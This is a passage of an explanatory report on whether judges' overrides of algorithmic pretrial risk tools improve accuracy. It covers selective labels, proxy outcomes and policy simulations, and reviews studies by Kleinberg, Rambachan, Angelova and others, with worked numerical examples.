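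Pretrial release suits this research partly because the law often limits what judges may consider. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, and officials explicitly told them so. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 comparison of judges with an algorithm also used bail decisions made under a narrow legal standard. Sentencing judges and college admissions officers may lawfully pursue several aims at once, so their overrides are harder to assess.

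Judges may not obey a legal limit. If some secretly punish defendants for the charge, a study can still show that they perform worse than the tool at the task the law gives them, but not that they are bad at predicting misconduct.

### Proxy outcomes

Tools and researchers often have to use a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Suppose 100 people are released in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 people in each group commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and a fifth in the other. The arrest rates are 15% and 6%, although both groups offend at the same rate. A judge who treats the two groups alike would appear to be ignoring a real difference in risk.

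Arrest data can even be misleading about which of two people is more likely to commit another crime. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) describe two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area has probably committed fewer crimes, because a crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely than the other to commit another crime, but more likely to be arrested again. If a judge released this person against the tool's advice, the arrest data could make the decision look wrong even if the judge was right about the risk of crime.

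In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did (cited in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues). Many risk tools leave out a person's address, but a record of past arrests can still reflect where that person lives.

More arrest data would not solve the problem, because a larger sample only measures arrests more precisely. The problem comes from errors that follow a pattern. If police missed crimes purely at random, arrests would still be a usable guide to who is riskier. To study patterned errors, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony cases but had to simulate the later crimes, since no one has a full record of actual offending. In medicine they could go further because they had a dataset that records both patients' health needs and spending on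 their care, which tools often predict instead of need.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if someone acts on it. Suppose a hospital tool flags 200 patients as likely to deteriorate. Doctors treat 100 of them and override the warning for the other 100, whom they judge to be safe. Without treatment, 40 of the treated patients would have deteriorated, but treatment prevents this in 30 of them, so only 10 deteriorate. Of the untreated patients, 10 also deteriorate.

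The hospital's records show that patients deteriorated after 20 of the 200 warnings, which makes the other 180 look false. Without treatment, 50 patients would have deteriorated. The doctors treated the group with four times the risk, but treatment lowered that group's rate to 10%, the same as the untreated group's, so the doctors look as though they chose whom to treat at random. If the hospital used these records to update the tool, the new version could give low scores to the kind of patient the old warnings had helped.

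The hospital, unlike a court that jails a defendant, has an outcome for everyone. But the outcomes of the patients it treated do not show what would have happened without treatment. Bail has the same problem. In Dane County, some defendants pay cash bail and go free, but they have money at stake, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done on a signature bond. Others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority ask the jail to hold them. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore judge every decision by what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

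A score might also affect a defendant's behaviour directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants do not know whether the judge has seen a recommendation, so that it can influence them only through her decision. This assumption could fail in a court like the one Esthappan observed, where judges mentioned the assessment aloud. A defendant who hears that he has been rated dangerous, or reliable, might act differently afterwards.

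In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that introducing a predictive tool amounts to a change in policy. Researchers should therefore study how the tool affects staff decisions and, through them, people's lives, instead of testing only its predictions. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how large these effects are. The hospital example suggests why they could be large wherever treatment or support works well.

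### Why a validated tool can still mislead

Most validation studies compare a tool's scores with the outcomes of people who were released. In the worked example, such a study would use the 600 released defendants and find a rearrest rate of 15%. If the tool had predicted 15%, it would appear perfectly calibrated. But 40% of the 200 people the judge detained could have been rearrested if released. The tool would be accurate for the people she released but badly wrong for the people whose recommendations she overrode.

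Research that found a 15% risk for such defendants therefore can't show whether the judge's 200 overrides were justified, because it covered only defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that field studies of risk tools rarely discuss distortions of this kind.

Selection can also make a good tool look poor. If judges detain the most dangerous of the people with high scores, the high scorers who remain free may behave almost as well as people with low scores. The tool would then seem to separate the two groups badly, even if it would have separated them well if everyone had been released.

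Testing a tool against past human decisions treats those decisions as correct. If an employer measures a hiring tool by how often it picks the applicants managers picked, every disagreement counts as the tool's error, even when the manager chose badly. The test measures how closely the tool matches managers' choices, so it cannot show whether managers should override the tool.

### Which designs address which problem

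No single study design deals with all of these difficulties.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give detained people the outcomes of released people with the same score or record | Selective labels | Assumes that judges have no useful private information |
| Calculate assumption-free bounds | Selective labels | The range may be too wide to be useful |
| Compare lenient and strict judges who receive similar cases | Selective labels, including private information | No outcomes for people whom every judge detains |
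| Show the score to judges in randomly chosen cases | Selective labels and changed outcomes, when comparing judges with and without the tool | Gives only bounds for the tool alone |
| Compare outcomes before and after a tool arrives | Changed outcomes | Other reforms often arrive at the same time |
| Study decisions that the law bases on risk alone | Omitted payoffs | Judges may have unlawful aims |
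| Pay volunteers for accurate predictions about written cases | Omitted payoffs | Removes the private information that real judges have |
| Use a more direct measure, such as health needs instead of spending | Proxy outcomes | Rarely available for crime |

The comparison of lenient and strict judges goes back to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who called their version "contraction". Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants by quasi-random assignment. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one releases 700. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 with the highest risk scores. They know the outcomes of the remaining 700, so they can compare them with the 700 whom the strict judge released. The method has a subtle bias because it leaves out the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. If she detained them for good reasons that were missing from the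 tool's data, the tool's results look better partly because of her judgement.

Researchers can also randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees the score. The cases with and without the score then include about the same number of people who would do no harm if released, so researchers can measure how the score changes the number of needless detentions without knowing how many there were in either group. They must still assume that what a judge learns from one defendant's score doesn't affect her decision about the next defendant, whose score she can't see.

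## How is following the tool more often simulated?

A policy simulation estimates what would have happened in past cases if judges had followed a tool more closely than they did. It is inexpensive and doesn't affect whether anyone is jailed. But court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released or which recommendations judges would have accepted, so the researcher has to assume or estimate both.

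### From old cases to a simulated result

To simulate following the tool, researchers first score past cases. In *Smart decarceration*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque studied 28,188 people who entered a large county jail system in the southeastern United States in 2017 and 2018. The court had released 19,989 before trial and detained the other 8,199 throughout. The PSA's new-arrest score needs no interview, so the researchers could calculate it for everyone years later from official records.

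The simulation then needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. DeMichele and colleagues ranked everyone by score and tested different cut-offs for release. This kind of rule uses only the score, whereas the recommendations judges receive usually depend on the charge as well. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of courts' rulebooks, found that the rulebooks give the charge more weight than the score. It estimates that, at typical rates of adherence, scores explain only 20% to 36% of the variation in judges' decisions. Even a court that followed such a rulebook perfectly would not get the results of a simulation based on the score alone.

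The researcher must then fill in the missing outcomes. DeMichele and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether each detained person would have been arrested again if released. It used 18 recorded facts, including age, criminal history and whether the court had set a bond. This method assumes that a detained person would have behaved like a released person with a similar record. The bond decision may reflect a little of what the judge saw in court, but it can't capture all of it.

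Finally, the researcher chooses an adherence rate and computes the results. DeMichele and colleagues assumed that judges follow the risk ranking every time. They estimated that releasing people by risk could cut pretrial incarceration by 7% and new arrests by 13%.

The figures below are invented and show one complete simulation. The rule releases as many people as the judges did, starting with those who have the lowest scores. It releases everyone in the low band and 250 people chosen at random from the medium band.

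| Risk band | People | Judges released | Of these, missed court | Judges detained | Rule releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 500 |
| Medium | 300 | 210 | 42 | 90 | 250 |
| High | 200 | 140 | 56 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 138 | 250 | 750 |

Suppose detained people would have missed court as often as released people in the same band, which is 10% of the time in the low band and 20% in the medium band. Under the rule, 50 people from the low band and 50 from the medium band would miss court. The total would fall from 138 to 100, about 28%, with no change in the number of people in jail.

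The same simulation can hold the number who miss court at 138 and reduce detention instead. Releasing everyone in the low and medium bands leads to 110 people missing court. In the high band, 40% miss court, so releasing another 70 people from it brings the total to 138. The court then detains 130 people instead of 250, a drop of 48%. Simulations often report both reductions, but a court could not achieve both in full.

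The last step is to vary the assumptions. The judges and the rule agree on releasing 575 people, of whom 75 miss court. Only the rule releases the other 175. If detained people are m times as likely to miss court as released people in the same band, 25m of those 175 will miss court, and the rule's total will be 75 + 25m. When m is 2, the total is 125, which is only 9% better than the judges' result. When m is 3, the total is 150, which is worse. The gain disappears when m reaches about 2.5. Readers can then consider whether judges are likely to be that good at spotting risk that isn't in the records.

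### Why the adherence rate is not enough

A researcher modeling overrides has to decide which recommendations judges reject as well as how many. Suppose a judge and a tool each decide the same 1,000 cases, and every decision is either right or wrong. They agree in 700 cases and are both wrong in 70 of those. In the other 300, the tool is right in 180 and the judge in 120.

The tool alone makes 70 + 120 = 190 errors, or 19%. The human alone makes 70 + 180 = 250, or 25%.

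Now the human sees the tool's recommendation, overrides it in 150 of the 300 disagreements and accepts it in the other 150. If she picks the 150 overrides at random, she is right in 40% of them, as in all 300 disagreements, so 90 are wrong. The tool is also wrong in 40% of the 150 recommendations she accepts, which adds 60 errors. With the 70 errors in the cases where both agreed, the total is 220, an error rate of 22%.

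She may instead be good at choosing when to override. If she is right in 90 of the 150 overrides, she makes 60 wrong ones. Her view was correct in 120 of the disagreements, so she also gives way wrongly in 30. The errors total 70 + 60 + 30 = 160, or 16%, which is better than either the human or the tool alone. If she is right in only 30 overrides, she makes 120 wrong ones and gives way wrongly in 90 cases. The errors then total 280, or 28%, which is worse than either alone.

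| Correct overrides (of 150) | Wrong overrides | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total errors, with the 70 shared ones | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 90 | 60 | 30 | 160 | 16% |
| 75 | 75 | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 60 | 90 | 60 | 220 | 22% |
| 30 | 120 | 90 | 280 | 28% |
| 0 | 150 | 120 | 340 | 34% |

The adherence rate is 85% in every row because the final decision matches the recommendation in 850 of the 1,000 cases, so you can't learn anything about accuracy from an override rate alone.

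Each correct override removes one of the tool's 190 errors and each wrong one adds an error, so v overrides, of which r are correct, result in 190 + v − 2r errors. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct. That can happen even when the human is usually wrong in disagreements, provided she defers to the tool in the right cases.

If the overrides are random, the error rate rises linearly from 19% with no overrides to 25% with 300. In a simulation that picks overrides at random, more adherence will therefore always reduce errors, as long as the tool alone makes fewer errors than the human alone. The researcher builds in this result by assuming that the human can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones.

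### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) was the founding study of this kind and used bail decisions in New York City. Its model built decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. In one simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear, which the paper calls "crime", by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. Alternatively, it cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

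Both results involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, possibly for good reasons missing from the records. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared lenient and strict judges who received similar cases, and took real outcomes from the lenient judges' records. If the simulated rule frees a kind of defendant whom even the lenient judges would jail, the researcher must still assume an outcome. The comparison also works best if strict and lenient judges have equally good private information and differ only in how much risk they accept.

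Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether judges might have had goals other than court attendance. In their simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, so a judge who wanted mainly to prevent violence would have had little reason to prefer the actual decisions.

Part of the gain came from defendants with the highest risk scores. According to DeMichele and colleagues' summary of the study, judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, whose rearrest rate was 63%. The summary also cites a 2023 study by other researchers, in which 466 of the 1,326 people with the highest PSA score for new arrest were released before trial.

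The 24.7% gain is calculated as if the model decided every case. If judges followed the model in a randomly chosen half of the cases where they disagreed with it, the expected gain would be half as large, about 12%. If the judges chose which half, the gain could be larger or smaller, and missed hearings could even increase.

### Weaker assumptions about what judges want

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed New York's bail decisions with weaker assumptions than Kleinberg and colleagues had, who pooled all the judges and compared them with one model. In a working paper of the same name, Rambachan (2022) argues that their approach supports conclusions about the judges only if every judge has the same aims, those aims do not depend on who the defendant is, and the judges' private information does not vary from one judge to another.

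He therefore tested judges one at a time for what he calls systematic prediction mistakes. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), reporting on the New York analysis, describes these as decisions that result from misjudging how likely groups of defendants are to miss court, given their recorded characteristics. A judge who estimates the risk correctly but is unusually lenient towards young people has not made such a mistake.

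Rambachan proves that no one can detect mistakes of this kind from the data without further assumptions. Any decisions a judge makes will fit some set of aims if she may care about every recorded characteristic for its own sake, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all had they been released. He therefore assumes that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, may affect how a judge wants to treat people, and that the rest matter to her only as evidence of risk. He also uses the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to limit how risky each judge's jailed defendants could have been.

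In a hypothetical example of the test, a judge handles two groups of defendants of the same race and age. Those in the first group have a history of missed hearings, and those in the second have clean records. She releases some of the first group, and 40% of those released miss court. The second group has 100 people. She releases 60 of them, of whom 6 miss court, and jails the other 40.

A more lenient judge with a similar group of 100 clean-record defendants releases 95, and 11 of them miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total for the group would be only 16. Of the 60 defendants the first judge releases, 6 miss court, so at most 10 of the 40 she jails (25%) would have missed court.

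Private information can't explain this pattern. If the judge considers everything she saw in court and applies one risk cut-off to people of the same race and age, she releases those below it and jails those above it. The people she released should then be safer on average than the people she jailed. Instead, she released people with a 40% risk and jailed people whose risk was at most 25%.

Rambachan ran this test on the 25 judges who heard the most cases in his sample, using 243,118 of their cases from November 2008 to November 2013. He trained a risk model on other judges' cases and sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The model had an AUC of about 0.69, close to that of ordinary pretrial tools. Five of the 25 judges failed when the test allowed their preferences to depend on the defendant's race and age, and eight failed when it allowed them to depend on race and whether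 the charge was a felony. These counts are corrected for the false positives expected from running many tests. Without that correction, about half the judges failed.

The published version, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, describes the result as "at least 20% of judges". The figure is a minimum because a judge can make mistakes that the test is too weak to detect. It comes from 25 busy judges, and a less experienced group might do better or worse.

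For every judge who failed the test before the correction, the largest error involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands. Most of these errors concerned Black defendants. Where the data were informative, the judges had underreacted to differences in risk. In Rambachan's example of underreaction, the true risks for two kinds of defendant are 80% and 20%, but the judge acts as if they were 67% and 33%.

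The main objection to Rambachan's test is that it allows judges to treat felonies differently from misdemeanors, but not one felony differently from another except as evidence of risk. Yet in Goh and colleagues' later New York data, judges were far less willing to follow release recommendations for weapons charges than for assault. A judge who wanted to detain people on weapons charges regardless of risk could fail the test without misjudging anyone's chance of missing court. She would still be departing from the aim set by New York law.

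Rambachan then simulated having the algorithm replace the judges who had failed the test. He scored the results on missed court dates and needless detentions, trying many different weights for the two. Because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, he compared the worst results that the data allowed for the judges and for the algorithm.

Replacing all of a judge's decisions with the algorithm's improved results under most weightings of needless detentions against missed court dates. But when one needless detention counted 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as one missed court date, results were no better or were worse. For some weights, the algorithm's worst-case result was up to 25% worse than the judge's. Replacing the judge's decisions only in the two safest and two riskiest bands never made results worse and improved them by up to 20%. Replacing judges who had passed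 the test could also make results worse.

Following the tool in every case can therefore be worse than following it in only some, even for judges who make clear mistakes. In the middle bands, judges' private information may improve decisions more than the algorithm's corrections would. This fits Judge Williams's comment to Esthappan that the score was most useful when it was very high or very low. A court that wanted judges to follow a tool more often would have reason to start with cases that have very high or very low scores. However, Rambachan simulated automatic decisions, and judges who receive advice can still reject it.

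### Comparing judges with different adherence rates

Researchers can also compare real judges instead of choosing an adherence rate themselves. If some judges follow a tool often and others rarely, and both groups receive similar defendants, the first group's results suggest what would happen if the second group followed the tool more.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues made such a comparison in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024). When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges' age, previous occupation and the area they represented helped predict how often they followed the tool, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with what they knew about the judges. When judges departed from the recommendation, they often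 did so because they gave more weight than the tool to criminal history and the grade of the charge.

Judges who followed the tool at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate. Recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where adherence was higher. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges with low adherence followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial gaps without harming public safety.

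That conclusion depends on both groups of judges receiving similar defendants, which they may not, because adherence is linked to a judge's area. If judges mostly hear cases from their own area, those in places with less crime might find it easier to follow recommendations to release. The low recidivism among their defendants would then partly reflect where those defendants live. Assigning each judge a mix of cases from the whole jurisdiction would remove this problem.

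The meaning of the recidivism rate also depends on whom it covers and for how long. Suppose each group of judges receives 1,000 defendants. The low followers release 200, the high followers release 600, and police rearrest 15% of the released people in each group before trial. That makes 30 rearrests for the low followers and 90 for the high followers. Equal rates among released people would therefore not support the claim about public safety.

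Anwar and colleagues compare everyone assigned to the judges, which is the right group for their claim. Equal rates in that group are more surprising, because people in jail can't be arrested for crimes in the community. The extra people whom high followers released may have committed almost no crimes, or detention may delay crime or make it more likely after people leave jail. DeMichele and colleagues cite several studies that link pretrial detention to higher recidivism. If detention has either effect, equal rates over a long period could conceal more arrests before trial and fewer afterwards. A finding of "no difference" also needs to be precise enough to rule out an increase that the public would care about.

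Even if the comparison between judges is sound, a rule that made low followers follow the tool as often as high followers may not produce the same results. The low followers might override different recommendations from the ones high followers choose to override. In the example with 150 overrides, two judges with the same adherence rate had error rates of 16% and 28%. The prediction is most reliable if the low followers would come to accept the same kinds of recommendations that the high followers accept now.

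### Why simulated gains may not appear

Courts that introduced risk tools have seen smaller changes than the simulations suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Anwar and colleagues attribute the small effect on money bail and detention to judges frequently ignoring the recommendations.

If judges ignored recommendations at random, the gains would be smaller but of the same kind. But judges often accept harsh recommendations more readily than lenient ones, which can increase the number of people detained. In the invented court where judges released 750 of 1,000 people, the rule would release 175 people whom the judges had detained and detain 175 whom they had released. Suppose the judges follow the rule in 90% of the disagreements where it is harsher and 30% of those where it is more lenient. On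 average, they then detain 157.5 more people and release 52.5 more, so the number in jail rises from 250 to 355.

The number of people who miss court falls from 138 to about 89, below the 100 in the original simulation. Someone who looked only at attendance would consider the policy a success, but most of the improvement would come from jailing 42% more people. In the original simulation, attendance improved with no increase in detention. Researchers can avoid this mistake by setting separate adherence rates for harsh and lenient recommendations.

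Judges may also change their thresholds when a tool is introduced, but a simple simulation treats their preferences as fixed. When Kentucky added a recommendation to its existing score, a simulation that treated the tool only as a source of information would have predicted no effect, but Albright found that lenient bail became more common. If the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame, its effect could shrink after a notorious crime. Judges also differ in how often they follow the tool, so the average for one group may not apply to another.

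When judges change their threshold, they can also change decisions on which they already agreed with the tool. Suppose judges in the invented court accept the rule's advice to release all 100 low-risk people they had been detaining. They then worry that they have released too many people, and detain 100 of the 210 medium-risk people they used to release. Detention stays at 250. If detained people in the low band are as risky as released ones, 10 more people from that band miss court and 20 fewer from the medium band do. The total who miss court falls from 138 to 128, a reduction of 7% instead of 28%.

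The tool may also change what judges think before they decide. Simulations usually treat a judge's past decisions as her own opinion and then model when she would defer to the tool. But a judge who reads the score first may never form the contrary opinion that the simulation assumes she has. In the example with 300 disagreements, she might never form some of the 120 correct opinions, along with some of the 180 wrong ones. A tired judge who starts from the score could follow it often because she has stopped looking for the facts that made her best overrides correct.

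## Are judges' overrides more accurate than the tool?

In the most direct study of this question, judges' overrides made bail decisions less accurate on average, although a minority of judges improved on the tool. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

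Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. They still responded to the tool, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Unlike these judges, those in New York rarely departed from the harsher recommendations.

### Separating skill from leniency

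A judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better than anyone else at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate. They take the misconduct rate among the people she released and subtract the rate that would have resulted from releasing the same share of defendants in order of their risk scores:

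difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate.

A negative difference means that the judge's overrides made her decisions more accurate, and a positive one means that they made them less accurate.

In an invented example, four judges each receive a similar group of 1,000 defendants. If a judge released the 700 with the lowest risk scores, 10% of them would miss court or face a new arrest. The rate would be 12% for the lowest 800, 14% for the lowest 900 and 16% for all 1,000. If the judge chose people at random, the rate would be about 16% however many the judge released. The tool recommends releasing 900.

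| Judge | People released | Judge's misconduct rate | Tool's rate for the same number | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 900 | 12% | 14% | −2 |
| C | 800 | 14% | 12% | +2 |
| D | 800 | 17% | 12% | +5 |

Judge A has the lowest misconduct rate, but only because she is strict. She overrides 200 recommendations to release, yet she ranks people exactly as the tool does, and the tool would have the same 10% misconduct rate if it also released 700 people. Judge B has a higher misconduct rate than Judge A but is the better judge of risk. Judge C's 14% rate equals the rate that the tool's recommendations would produce, but she jails 100 more people than the tool recommends. Judge D would have done better by choosing at random whom to jail, because the people she jails are safer than the people she releases.

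### Where the missing outcomes come from

Because of selective labels, court records contain each judge's misconduct rate but not the tool's. Without further assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by using the court's rota. Judges took turns covering the shifts, so those working the same kind of shift in the same period received similar defendants. The average risk of people below a given score was therefore about the same in every judge's caseload. The most lenient judges released most of these people, so their records contain most of the outcomes needed to estimate that risk.

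Suppose researchers want to estimate the misconduct rate if a court released all 800 people with the lowest scores. One judge releases 80% of such people, and 10% of those she releases engage in misconduct. Another releases 90%, and the rate is 11%. A straight line through these two points reaches 12% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues fitted such a line to the results of all 62 judges. They repeated this for a series of score cut-offs to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at every judge's level of leniency.

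Unlike some other methods that use a rota, this one doesn't require judges to be equally skilled. It does require the line to keep its direction over the last stretch, where there are few or no judges. If the people whom even lenient judges jail are unusually dangerous, the line will end too low and make the tool look better than it is.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off. They then made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool, compared with 90% in the main analysis. The figures are close because at least one judge generally released everyone at the lower scores, so the researchers had little to assume.

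### How much accuracy the overrides cost

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points at the judges' existing release rates, a 15% increase relative to the average rate of 15.9%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a rule that releases people at random.

These figures come from the September 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the abstract, they again report that 90% of judges did worse and 10% did better, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The abstract does not include the 2.4 points or the 69%.

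A rough calculation from the working paper's averages shows that the overrides did damage because the people judges detained against the tool's advice were safer than the people they released against it. About 29% of those released against the tool's advice missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with about 14% of those released in line with it. Among the people detained against the tool's advice, only about 10% would have done so if released. That last figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, but even 23% would be well below 29%.

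The finding that most judges did worse than random is less certain. The estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half. The estimate also depends on the hardest quantity to estimate, which is what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released everyone. Angelova and colleagues put it at 14.7%. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those engaged in misconduct. For the overall rate to be 14.7%, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so. But if the 14.7% is off by 1 point, the 9% is off by about 6, so the detained defendants may have been as risky as the released ones, or riskier.

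Angelova and colleagues also conclude that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. Even if their estimate is right, the number of missed hearings and new arrests would have risen, because about 1,950 more people a year would have been free before trial and some of them would have missed court or committed crimes.

With only 62 judges, some of whom decided few cases, luck could account for some of the differences between them. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's predicted misconduct rate was 1 percentage point above the tool's in the first half, it was on average 0.69 points above in the second. So the differences partly reflect lasting skill. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use in grading them.

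The 90% is consistent with Rambachan's figure of at least 20% of judges in New York, because a judge can pass his test and still predict less accurately than a tool.

The city's tool was simple. Angelova and colleagues estimated that a stronger machine-learning model, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built for New York, would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95%.

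### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The high-skill group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was under 90%, so it probably included some who were slightly worse. As a group, however, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

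The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also used the facts in the tool's formula similarly. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the risk score alone would justify.

Angelova and colleagues then trained models to predict each group's release decisions from the facts in the formula. If the judges had followed these models, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. In reality, the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, most likely because private information helped the high-skill judges but misled the low-skill ones.

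Some of this information was in the printed report judges received. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, although both predicted misconduct.

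Such consistent misuse of the facts in the formula and the report accounts for only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the low-skill judges exceeded the tool's misconduct rate. The rest comes from decisions that these facts do not predict, as one would expect if the judges were reacting to noise.

Low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same score. The report did not include what a defendant could afford, so a judge setting bail had to guess whether the defendant could pay. If she guessed wrong, a low-risk defendant without savings could stay in jail while a riskier one with money was released. Low-skill judges did especially badly in cases where they set money bail.

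High-skill judges were more likely to release people under supervision (by 13 points), with drug or alcohol conditions (9 points) or with an order not to contact someone (7 points). If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the low misconduct rates among the people they released may reflect skill at choosing conditions, and would then overstate how well these judges predicted risk. The measure can't separate the two skills because it compares the judges' actual results with an estimate of what would have happened to other released defendants.

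Low-skill judges seem to account for most of the tendency to become harsher after an unrelated violent arrest. In the four shifts after a hearing for someone arrested for murder or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. High-skill judges' release rate barely changed. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is only suggestive.

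The judge who heard such a case was usually not the one who had released the person. Across all judges, release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. The people detained as a result were mostly those the tool recommended releasing, and detaining them did not noticeably lower misconduct among the people judges still released.

A survey of 28 of the judges gives similar hints. The high-skill judges said they gave less weight to demographic facts such as race when setting money bail, and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this could be due to chance, because the sample was 62 and no other characteristic showed a clear result.

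### Other aims, other outcomes, other courts

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether some judges seemed less accurate only because they were pursuing other aims. They repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and arrests for violent crimes, and found similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

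At least 74% of judges did worse than the tool within every group that Angelova and colleagues examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. Leniency towards the young or strictness about serious charges therefore doesn't seem to explain most judges' lower accuracy, because a judge with such a preference should look better when compared with the tool only among defendants of similar age or with similar charges. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps in release. These tests don't rule out motives that vary within the groups, such as sympathy for a defendant who is caring for a child.

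Another objection is that arrests partly reflect where police patrol. The test that used only missed hearings best addresses this, because courts record absences themselves. But it relies on fewer events, since most released people who engaged in misconduct were arrested again but did not miss a hearing.

The results may not apply elsewhere, because judges in this city had much less private information than a judge who hears both sides argue. They generally made up their minds from the printed report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. A fuller hearing might give judges better reasons to override, but it would also expose them to more irrelevant detail. The trial in Dane County, where a commissioner heard from both sides, at first seems to conflict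 with these results.

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, compared the New York State Parole Board's decisions with a model's predictions. They checked the model against people whom the board had refused to release and who later left prison when their sentences ended, which supplied some of the missing outcomes. They estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. The study doesn't examine overrides, but it suggests that inaccurate release decisions are not limited to one city's bail court.

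### Overrides in probation and parole

Probation and parole officers supervise people in the community, either instead of prison or after it. A tool recommends how closely to supervise each person, and officers can choose a higher or lower level. Researchers can see whether each person is arrested again, whatever level the officer chose, so the data do not have the large gap that detention creates in bail data. But closer supervision may itself prevent crime, which makes the outcomes harder to interpret.

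Most studies compare how well the supervision level predicts new arrests before and after the override. The largest, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covered 259,571 people under US federal supervision. The federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, adds up points for 15 factors and sorts people into four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate and high. Officers overrode the level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always to raise it.

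Federal policy allowed overrides for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. Officers could also override at their discretion if they gave reasons and a supervisor approved. The table covers only people with an override and measures accuracy by the AUC for arrests over the next two years.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of level after override |
|---|---|---|---|
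| Policy: sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy: other groups | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

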